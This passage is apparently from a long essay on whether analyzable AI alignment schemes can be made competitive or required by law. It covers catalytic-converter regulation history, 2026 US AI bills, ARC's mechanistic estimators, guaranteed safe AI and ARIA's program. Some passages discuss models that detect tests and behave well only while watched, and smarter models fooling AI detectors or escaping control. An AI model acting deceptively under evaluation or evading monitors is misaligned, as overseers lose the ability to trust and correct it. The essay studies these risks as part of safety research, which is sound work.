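The scheme would also give inspectors something to check. Nobody can reliably tell whether a finished network is aligned by looking at it, but inspectors might be able to verify how a developer trained it. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the network being trained. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the developer's records and rerun parts of the training to see whether they match. A successful inspection would show that the developer followed the scheme, but it would be evidence of safety only if there is also a good argument that the scheme cannot produce a system that works against its developers.

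Inspection would expose details of how each country trains its models that rivals would want. All of these benefits also depend on a scheme that nobody has found yet, so a government that joins a halt has to accept that the halt may last a very long time.

### How it could help a legal standard

A regulator in one country has a similar problem. It cannot easily order companies to do what nobody has done, especially when they know the technology better than it does and can say that it is impossible. A working example weakens that defense, even if it is slow and expensive. It also partly addresses Soares's worry about fake solutions, because outside experts can look for holes in the argument for an analyzable scheme.

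Requiring every developer to use a safe scheme removes the competitive disadvantage of using one. Suppose two companies sell similar AI services for $100, and a safe scheme would raise the price to $120. If only one company adopts it, customers move to the other. If the law requires both to adopt it, neither gains an advantage over the other, though both may lose sales to people who decide that $120 is too much.

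Legislators can go further and set a technology-forcing standard, a legal requirement that industry cannot yet meet cheaply, to make it develop the means. The best-known example is the limits on car exhaust that the US Congress passed in 1970.

### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The device that eventually met those limits already existed. In the 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry patented a catalytic converter for cars, which passes exhaust over a metal coating that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. But the lead in gasoline ruined the coating, and carmakers had little commercial reason to install a part that buyers would pay for and barely notice. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large US carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it.

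The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 1975 models to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models. 1976 models had to cut nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from the 1971 level. Congress based these figures on what it thought public health required, and knew that the industry had no proven way to reach them. Companies faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules. To get a one-year extension from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company had to show that it had tried in good faith and that the technology wasn't available.

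A General Motors vice-president warned that putting catalytic converters on every 1975 model could completely stop the company's production. Honda, which then sold few cars in the United States, undercut such warnings with a cleaner-burning engine that met the 1975 limits in EPA tests without a converter. The agency at first refused to delay the limits. In 1973 a federal appeals court told it to reconsider, partly because the judges did not believe that any official would shut down the car industry. They also worried that a last-minute retreat would punish whichever company had spent the most on complying.

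The EPA then granted an extra year under looser interim limits, and soon did the same for nitrogen oxides. Congress postponed the limits again in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and the EPA postponed them once more in 1975. In 1977, when carmakers were about to build 1978 models that would have been illegal, Congress rewrote the schedule.

| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year when the limit took effect |
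|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, phased in |

Even the interim limits were strict enough to make carmakers adopt the converter, and about 85 percent of new cars had one in 1975. The EPA also made large filling stations sell unleaded gasoline, because leaded gasoline ruins converters. Most estimates of the added price were between $100 and $300, on a car that sold for around $5,000. Buyers recovered some of this by spending less on fuel. Engineers had made earlier engines less efficient to keep their exhaust clean, and once the converter cleaned the exhaust, they could tune the engines for efficiency again. Average fuel economy rose by more than 10 percent in one year.

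New cars emit about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than cars of the late 1960s did. In 1997 the EPA estimated that the Clean Air Act had cost about half a trillion dollars by 1990 and brought about $22 trillion in benefits. That estimate also covers factories and power plants, so it is little help in judging whether the car limits alone were worth their cost. But the episode does show that a common requirement can turn a device nobody wanted into standard equipment within five years, and how quickly a government gives way when the largest companies all say they will miss a deadline.

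### Where the comparison with AI fails

The EPA could give way because officials could tighten the limits later. Each year of delay meant another year of dirtier air, which was bad for many people's health, but the hydrocarbon limits still count as a success even though they arrived five years late. If an unaligned AI escapes human control, there may be no chance to correct the mistake, so an AI safety standard that arrived five years late could be useless.

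Officials could also measure the pollution they wanted to limit. They ran a car on rollers, collected its exhaust and weighed the pollutants, so Congress could set a limit and let companies choose how to meet it. Honda met it by changing its engine, while most other companies added a catalytic converter. No comparable test exists for whether an AI will stay aligned once it is powerful enough to resist correction. Soares compares the problem to making someone mock dictator of a town to find out how they would rule the country. Good behavior in the town would be little evidence of how they would rule, because the townspeople could still throw them out.

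In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on exhaust tests by installing software in millions of diesel cars that recognized the test and cut emissions only while it lasted. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an advanced AI might work out for itself that someone was testing it. Regulators therefore have a reason to want an argument about how an AI works as well as a record of what it has done. Having to judge whether that argument is right would make their job harder than the EPA's.

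The burden on the AI industry might also be much larger. The first catalytic converters added perhaps 2 to 6 percent to the price of a car, and Houdry had shown years earlier that the idea worked. Yudkowsky's estimate starts at 50 percent more time, for a scheme that doesn't exist. If Congress repeatedly relaxed the smaller requirement, it would face much more pressure to relax the larger one.

### Foreign competitors

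Foreign carmakers had to meet the American limits to sell cars in America. A rule for AI could bind foreign companies with American customers in the same way. But controlling access to the market is not enough, because a dangerous AI can do harm in countries where nobody sells it.

Anthropic's Amodei wants legislation to slow development, but in an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* he again rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build AI first. He would keep American companies ahead by denying China chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centers. In InfoCom's account of the proposal, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a secure lead over China would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. President Trump, by contrast, has used the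 risk that China catches up to argue for milder rules.

Export controls can offset a scheme's competitive disadvantage only if they give its developer a long enough lead. By Yudkowsky's figures, if a reckless project takes a year, a careful American one would have to start at least six months earlier to finish at the same time. A head start, like a pause, cannot make up for a permanent limit on what the finished system can do. MIRI's proposed agreement would include China, which is far more difficult to arrange but doesn't depend on one side staying ahead. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the AI company employees who petitioned for pacing similarly asked the US government to support an international effort.

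### Uneven enforcement

A rule that binds only some developers still puts them at a disadvantage to the rest, which was the original objection. In September 2026 the heads of the main American AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures, such as safety audits. Amodei welcomed it but warned that the public would be in danger if even one company backed away from its commitments.

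Laws can leave gaps too. The AI Kill Switch Act, pending in the House, would have the Department of Homeland Security require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A requirement to use an analyzable scheme would also need to cover training and use inside the company, because a model can already be dangerous at those stages.

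Rules also need someone to apply them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills now before Congress. The group said that version would have overridden state laws immediately, while the private evaluators it relied on would have taken years to establish themselves. In the meantime, developers would have faced neither the state laws nor the new rules.

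A single state might be able to bind the whole industry for a while. California's outgoing governor has recommended that the state gain powers to shut down a model in an emergency and to cap the computing power companies use for AI research done by AI. None of this is law. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that companies could not escape such rules by leaving, since they cannot move all their researchers out of the state within months, and some of the rules could apply to any company that does business there. He thinks a court challenge is the bigger risk. Even if the rules survived in court, they would not apply to a developer in China, and companies could move out of the state over several years.

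### A standard built around the wrong scheme

If the law requires a particular scheme and every developer complies, a flaw discovered later will be in every frontier system, and any developer who had been trying something different will have had to stop. Soares gives a reason to take this risk seriously even for a scheme that experts understand well. Newton's mechanics passed almost every test for two centuries, yet it would give wrong predictions for a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light. Only small anomalies, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit, hinted at the problem. A theory of how AI thinks would likewise face its first real test when an AI first had the chance to take power.

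Something like this happened with the catalytic converter. The EPA's 1975 postponement came after researchers found that converters could produce sulfuric acid mist, and officials feared that reducing one pollutant would create another. Later measurements showed much less acid along roads than they had feared, and the converters stayed in use. The agency could wait for those measurements because a mistake would have done limited harm in the meantime.

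Legislators can make a standard easier to change. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, argued in comments published by Capitol Releases that perfect, fixed rules won't work when the technology moves faster than the law. He would rely on competing evaluators who are accountable for the results. A regulator could also require developers to have an argument that survives outside criticism, and withdraw approval if someone refutes it. The rule wouldn't name a scheme, so developers could adopt better ones without a change in the law. But a company that has already trained and deployed a system will fight the withdrawal, and the car industry won most fights of that kind.

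An analyzable scheme is still a better basis for a standard than an unanalyzed one, because people have some chance of finding the flaw on paper before systems fail.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

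Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Independent organizations would evaluate the models. This places the burden on the developer, as Russell wants, though how heavy it is would depend on what counts as adequate evidence.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among them. The government would place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, could make companies limit how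 fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said companies ought to be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use.

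The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The revision adds self-improving AI as a new category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The version that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July gives more detail on how evaluation would work (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Licensed evaluators would assess the largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Evaluators would propose their own methods and could lose their licenses if new technology made those methods obsolete or if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous.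 The regulator would review its rules for the frameworks at least once a year.

The July text counts a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. That works against a developer who gives up capability for safety, because a more capable model offers more benefits and so can pass with a larger risk. The test could still favor an analyzable scheme if evaluators assumed a high risk whenever nobody could explain why a model was safe, but the definition doesn't require them to.

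Other proposals go further in some ways. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently ban superintelligence, which they define to include systems that match human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because the ban would be permanent, an analyzable scheme would not lift it. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies to have a public charter. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would have officials use test results to recommend standards and licensing requirements, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

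None of these proposals would make developers use an analyzable scheme. They rely on testing, outside evaluation and emergency powers, and a developer whose model passed could deploy it without being able to explain why it was safe. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to allowing such a requirement, because the government could write one into its safety standards. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could include analysis of a model's design in its method. But if developers could choose their evaluator, as in the market Freedman describes, many would prefer one that asked only for tests.

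## The view that an analyzable scheme can be made competitive

A law that makes every developer use an analyzable scheme would be easier to pass if the scheme reduced competitiveness only slightly. Some researchers think the reduction could be so small that developers would adopt the scheme without a law. They reject the objection's first premise, that schemes people can analyze in advance produce systems that fall well short of the unaligned benchmark.

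### Simple algorithms that scale

Christiano finds some encouragement in the simple algorithms that modern machine learning largely relies on, which looked good on paper and kept working as developers added data and computing power. One of them is gradient descent, which trains a neural network through small adjustments. A student can program it in an afternoon, and companies train frontier models with refinements of it. Christiano argues that an alignment scheme might be just as simple. People could then analyze it on paper, and it might work as well on large systems as on small ones.

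People understand gradient descent far better than they understand the networks it produces. This gap is not an obstacle for Christiano, because he wants a worst-case argument about the training procedure.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of AI research is that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. A scheme that depends on human understanding therefore seems likely to be less competitive. Christiano accepts that this may be bad news for alignment in general, but thinks it is great news for anyone looking for something really simple.

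The argument makes it more plausible that an analyzable scheme can be competitive, but it doesn't make it likely. Researchers kept the simple algorithms that worked and forgot many others that had looked just as good on paper. They could tell which ones worked because a better algorithm soon produces better scores. A flaw in an alignment scheme may stay hidden until the system is powerful, so trial and error is a worse way to find good schemes. Christiano counted feasibility among his biggest concerns about his own method.

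### Predicting a network's behavior without running it

ARC is trying to build one part of such a scheme. A developer can estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by running it on many inputs and counting. This takes far too long if catastrophes are rare, and the count is misleading if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. ARC wants to calculate the frequency from the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, using what it calls a mechanistic estimator.

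ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives an idealized example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and someone who understands the model can see that the conditions are independent. If each holds once in a million cases, all three hold once in 10<sup>18</sup>. A developer would have to run the model about 10<sup>18</sup> times to discover this by sampling. A developer who knows the conditions are independent needs only about three million runs, because they can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

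Real networks will not divide so neatly, so ARC set a general target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. If a developer runs a network 10,000 times, the average of those runs will typically miss the true average by about 1 percent of the output's standard deviation. The estimator has to come at least as close in about the same time as those runs take.

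ARC lets the estimator use an explanation of the network's structure, as long as the explanation is not much longer than the list of weights. An explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires the estimator to answer a family of related questions about the network, and judges it by its average error on questions picked at random.

An algorithm uses the explanation to make estimates, and people only need to understand why the algorithm gives good estimates, not the explanation itself. ARC expects that the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, which does not fit Shallow Review's description of the hoped-for methods as human-legible. The explanation can include concepts that the network uses but no person can grasp, so the developer doesn't have to give them up. ARC hopes to avoid the ceiling that worries Shlegeris in this way.

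### A worked example

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behavior resembles checked behavior. In a 2026 overview of the program, Michael Winer of ARC illustrates the rule with a problem about prime factors.

Each whole number up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So 10, which is 2 × 5, scores +1, and 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, scores −1. The problem is to estimate the average score without factoring a billion numbers.

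Suppose someone factors 1,000 of the numbers, chosen at random, and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, which add up to 40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates the average at 0.04. This assumes that the unfactored numbers resemble the factored ones.

A mechanistic estimator assumes that each score is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that the scores are independent, so its best guess for every unfactored number is zero. It divides the sum of the 1,000 known scores, 40, by all 2<sup>30</sup> numbers and gets about 0.00000004. If the scores do behave like independent coin flips, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of zero, so this estimate is roughly a thousand times closer to the true average than the sampler's.

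The estimate could also be very wrong. If every number above a million happened to score +1, the true average would be almost 1, but the estimator would still return roughly zero. ARC responds that such a pattern would have a reason, which someone could state and give to the estimator as advice. ARC calls this belief the no-coincidence principle. Mathematicians can prove the first of the two assumptions. Winer notes that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed.

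The rule matters for safety because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that developers try and badly on a few that they don't. Sampling would lead developers to conclude that the model was safe. With a mechanistic estimator, they could not reach that conclusion from good behavior alone, because the estimate would have to be based on a reason in the weights for the good behavior to continue.

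### What the estimator has to compete with

ARC's goal requires an estimator to be competitive with sampling, which is different from being competitive with the unaligned benchmark. An estimator could take less compute than testing and still add a lot to the cost of building a model.

Most of the extra computation would go into finding the explanation. ARC proposes running a second algorithm alongside the network's training to build the explanation as the structure appears. It conjectures that this would take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two take equally long, ARC counts that as an alignment tax of 100 percent, which it considers small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. That may well be right, but a flat 100 percent fails Christiano's strict test, which requires the overhead to fall towards zero, and even the looser 2021 version.

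The finished system might cost nothing extra to run. Winer expects that, for economic reasons, developers would use the estimator to align an ordinary neural network and then deploy that network. In Leike's terms, the scheme would have a large development tax, which a developer can pay with money and chips, and perhaps no performance tax.

### Results on random networks

ARC has shown that mechanistic estimators can beat sampling on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They set the weights at random, as developers do before training, and estimated the average output over random inputs.

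Their method starts from the inputs, whose distribution is known exactly. It uses this distribution and the first layer's weights to estimate the average value of each unit in that layer, how much the values vary, and which of them vary together. It then uses these figures, called cumulants, to estimate the same ones for the second layer, and continues to the output. No input passes through the network. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how values vary singly and in pairs, and higher orders measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking higher orders takes more computation and usually gives a better estimate.

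Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of layers, the best version of the method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only certain activation functions (the functions that units apply to their total input), but in experiments the method also worked with commonly used ones. On networks 256 units wide, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

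The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the last step of some networks to act as an alarm that went off only when a value exceeded 3. The method estimated the chance of alarms as rare as one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. Sampling with the same budget would usually produce no alarms, and its estimates would be less accurate on average than a guess of zero.

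This result bears most directly on safety, because a developer could train a network against the estimate. Ordinary training may never encounter a rare disaster, so the network never learns to avoid it. Wu and colleagues tried the idea on a very small scale by training a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and the trained network's weights soon stop being random.

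ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar methods for other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has.

Depth is still a weakness of methods like ARC's. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to find better estimators for random networks, allowing any method, including sampling. The first round used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second round the organizers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

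That change was less of a retreat than it may seem, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width, and large models are very wide. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 1 to 128. The networks on which ARC's method beat sampling by 10 to 100 times have a ratio of 1 to 64, as do those in the second round. The comparison is rough because GPT-3's layers are more complicated. Still, depth may not be what keeps the method from working on large models, and training is a much bigger obstacle.

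### What ARC cannot do yet

Winer describes a pipeline that would turn estimators into an alignment scheme. Developers would record structure as the network acquires it during training, give that structure to the estimator as advice, and estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. They would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. The estimator is the only part ARC has working versions of, and they work only for networks with no structure to record.

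ARC has tried a simple case of learned structure, a network with one very wide hidden layer and only the final set of weights trained. It reported substantial progress in 2025, but no full solution. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial problem in which someone has to point out structure to the estimator, and that continued failure to solve one would be "a huge red flag". According to AIcrowd's contest page, estimators for trained networks are the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

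ARC insists on watching the training because analyzing the finished network may not reveal what it has learned. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code except what the program does when it runs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analyzing them would not help, but an observer who had followed the training could still know what the network had learned, and when. The need to observe training would make the scheme hard to apply to a model that someone else had already trained.

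A different problem is that the estimators assume inputs follow a known mathematical distribution, which real data, such as the requests people send to a chatbot, do not. Reasoning about a network can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn that from samples because real-world data have not been optimized to fool anyone, whereas training optimizes a model to look good to people. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on this problem but now sees it as a series of limited technical questions.

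The gap in what ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection is the hardest to judge. This method would show whether an output looks good for the wrong reasons. In the diamond example, it would distinguish a real diamond from a faked picture of one. Winer writes that nobody has stated this hope as a precise conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold.

An estimator needs a definition of catastrophe, and ARC's simplest suggestion is to use a detector built from other AI models. But a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. The estimator would then calculate, perhaps very accurately, how often the detector raises an alarm, but developers need to know how often a catastrophe happens.

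David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he came to doubt the program. One complaint is that it is always a little unclear when someone has explained a model well enough. Some things inside a network are accidents that nobody can or should explain, so researchers need a way to decide which patterns require an explanation. A researcher who has since returned to ARC commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the answers in 2026 are clearer and more falsifiable than in 2025, so the program should succeed or fail faster. The matching sampling principle supports that claim, since anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling, but the claim is weaker for anomaly detection, where there is still nothing to check.

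### Guaranteed safe AI

ARC accepts best guesses where proofs are out of reach. A second group of researchers wants something closer to the guarantees that engineers give for bridges and aircraft. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out this approach in 2024 under the name guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them.
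- A specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for example by setting a limit on the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
- A verifier checks that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

Suppose developers want an AI to balance an electricity grid. The world model would cover power stations, lines, weather and demand. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below a set limit. The developers would train a controller, and the verifier would check an argument that the controller meets that limit under all conditions the model allows. If the check failed while the system was running, a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over.

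This would be expensive for people to do, but Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed that frontier AI do most of the work by helping experts write the world model and searching for the proofs. Nobody would have to trust these AI systems, because they would have to attach a certificate to each proof, and a program simple enough for people to verify by hand could check it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard even when checking it is easy. Guarantees should therefore become easier to produce as AI improves, contrary to the competitiveness objection.

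The obvious criticism is that a proof about a model may not hold in the real world. In Christiano's first failure story, an AI changes some configuration files and sends a harmless-looking email. If the world model leaves out email, the verifier can correctly prove that the plan is safe within the model, even if the plan would be a disaster in reality. A capable AI might find what the modelers left out.

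Dalrymple replies that the world model would not have to predict everything, because it could give a range of possibilities where the modelers were unsure, and the proof would have to hold for the worst of them. Dalrymple also proposes that teams of people audit the model, and that monitors compare it with incoming data and raise an alarm when the two disagree. These measures help with errors that people can imagine or that show up in the data in time, but less with omissions that nobody has noticed.

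Dalrymple partly concedes the point by advising that early applications be in areas that scientists already understand and can measure, and where small initial differences do not lead to very different results. A power grid fits that description fairly well, but an AI that talks to millions of people or does new research fits it badly. The approach could therefore be competitive in many valuable industries and still not work for general-purpose frontier systems.

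### How good the economics had to be

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed Dalrymple's plan with £59 million. The program, Safeguarded AI, aimed to refute three common beliefs that kept people from pursuing safety guarantees: that nobody could specify safety in the real world, that an AI meeting such a specification would not be economically competitive, and that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway.

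ARIA planned a separate demonstration to counter each belief. One group would build the modeling language and proof checker. A single well-protected organization would then use machine learning to produce a controller for some complex system, at first in simulation. The controller would have verified safety limits and outperform controllers without them. Other teams would use such systems in industry, for instance to manage supply chains or plan clinical trials. Companies in these fields often avoid AI because it is unreliable, so a guarantee might win customers that an ordinary model could not. ARIA hoped for at least one demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

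Dalrymple argued that leading countries and companies could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with guarantees, if guaranteed systems became able to defend humanity against rogue AI in less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. He did not expect guaranteed systems to match unconstrained AI across the economy.

The scheme could therefore lose almost 95 percent of the value and still be good enough for Dalrymple. It would be hopelessly uncompetitive in Christiano's terms, but Dalrymple wanted a handicap small enough for everyone to accept together. His plan is therefore close to the view that all developers should accept the handicap.

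The 5 percent figure depends on generous assumptions. Dalrymple assumes that whoever loses the race to a builder of guaranteed AI still gets at least 99 percent of what the winner gets, because the winner would share. Governments that doubted this would need a much better deal before they agreed to hold back.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA called off the selection of the organization that would do the machine learning. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's account of the decision. For a year, frontier models had improved faster than he had expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the organization would develop would soon arrive by default. He had already told colleagues that they would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they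 stopped, and the chief executive agreed to stop.

In 2026 ARIA made a second cancellation, dropping its planned call for applications in physical industries such as energy and transport, though it let the existing early projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had rested partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A system with guarantees could then have given people the benefits of very capable AI with much less risk. Companies released the capable models anyway, so customers no longer had to wait for a guarantee.

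Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning to the modeling and proof tools. She also writes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such safeguards is now less likely to come in time. The program now aims to make society more resilient.

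Its main product will be a free toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write software and other designs and prove them correct. The first applications are in cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. ARIA has invited teams to attack verified systems to test whether the guarantees hold. The program is due to end in late 2027.

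ARIA stopped before anyone had built the controller that was supposed to outperform its rivals, so the central economic claim went untested, and the cancellations don't prove that guarantees impose too great a competitive disadvantage. The reasons ARIA gave also support both sides. Faster progress makes proofs easier to find, and AI has already begun to write proofs for ordinary software on a large scale. But faster progress also leaves less time to develop an alternative and increases the disadvantage of waiting for one.

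ARIA has also changed what it hopes to verify. Its 2024 plan centered on guarantees about an AI system's own behavior, while the present one mostly concerns guarantees about the things AI produces. A verified firewall is useful even if it was written by an AI that nobody understands, but verifying the firewall doesn't show what that AI will do next. Ammann has not given up on verified AI controllers, but she acknowledges that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She hopes AI can instead learn to produce certificates that are hard to find but easy to check.

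### A guard that has to keep up

Bengio and colleagues proposed a related design in 2025, called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty, without pursuing goals in the world. Developers could use it on its own for research, or as a guard that estimates how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues expect its answers to become more reliable with more computation, so that safety and capability would improve together.

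Bengio has said that the guard must be at least as smart as the AI it watches, so it would need a great deal of computation. He hopes that a successful demonstration will persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. If the guard needs as much computation as the system it guards, the cost of training roughly doubles, much as in ARC's plan. A developer who could afford only a smaller guard would have a detector that a smarter model can fool.

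### Alignment work that raises capability

The most optimistic position is that the right alignment methods would improve AI systems enough to offset any competitive disadvantage. The 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* defends this position, starting from a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65 percent of whom disagreed that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The essay's main example is training on human ratings, which every leading company adopted because it makes models more useful as well as less harmful. In 2022, Anthropic found that such training made small models somewhat less capable but improved models above roughly 10 billion parameters.

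If an analyzable scheme had the same effect, developers would compete to adopt it. But commenters on the essay pointed out that a method can be profitable without making safe AI cheaper to build than unsafe AI. Alignment research may improve AI in general, and the easiest dangerous system may still be easier to build than the easiest safe one. Another commenter argued that a company still pays a tax if spending the same money elsewhere would have bought more capability.

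Training on human ratings is also close to the scheme that Christiano rejected in his first round of builder-breaker review, because a system can learn to produce results that only look good. The example therefore shows that some alignment methods can be competitive, but not that any analyzable one can. Weight-sparse models are a more direct test. Developers train them with almost all connections set to zero so that people can trace how they work.

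## The view that a scheme nobody uses at the frontier is still worth having

If no government requires an analyzable scheme and no researcher makes one competitive enough for developers to choose freely, developers would build the most capable systems without it. Some people would still want the scheme to exist, partly because a treaty or legal standard could require it. Developers might also adopt it later, once it is more competitive or an accident has changed their minds. Researchers might learn from it even if they never use it. A laboratory could also use it to build a system solely for alignment research, which would not have to compete with anyone's product.

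These benefits need no agreement among rivals. They do need time, so they are worth less to anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

### Keeping a scheme until people want it

An analyzable alignment scheme might go unused until developers had a reason to want it, as Houdry's catalytic converter did. Once Congress gave carmakers a reason to adopt the converter, they could move quickly, partly because they didn't have to invent it.

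The converter still suited the cars of 1975 because engines worked much as they had twenty years before. AI changes faster, and a scheme designed for one kind of network may be useless for the next. Schemes that work with many AI techniques, which Christiano prefers, offer some protection against this. But even a scheme that still fits may not help with existing systems. ARC's plan, for instance, depends on watching a network train, so a developer that adopted it after an accident would probably have to train its models again.

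The damage must also be bad enough to alarm people but mild enough for them to recover from, and they have to notice it. In 1979 Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer who worked on computer security, imagined how a hostile intelligence service might view American military computers. The Americans had developed technology that could protect the machines, but they had stopped work on it and would not fix the problem until they had verified examples of someone exploiting it, so the spies only had to avoid detection. An AI that hid its misbehavior could deprive people of a warning in the same way.

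Schell's technology was a small component that people could analyze completely. Engineers have been trying to get such designs adopted for more than fifty years, and two of their projects had very different outcomes.

### The VAX security kernel

By the late 1960s, many people could use one computer at the same time. The US military wanted to keep classified files on machines that people without security clearance also used, but a government task force concluded that no available system could do this safely. In 1972 an expert panel proposed a single mechanism that would check every attempt to reach information, protect itself from tampering, and be small and simple enough for people to analyze and test in full. Schell called his version a security kernel.

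The Defense Department later decided to evaluate commercial products instead of ordering its own. In 1983 it published its criteria, known as the Orange Book. The classes ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1. To reach A1, a company had to show, partly by formal proof, that the system's specification obeyed a mathematical model of security. The company did not have to prove that the program matched the specification. Officials had drafted a higher class that required this, but dropped it because the tools of the time could not handle programs of that size.

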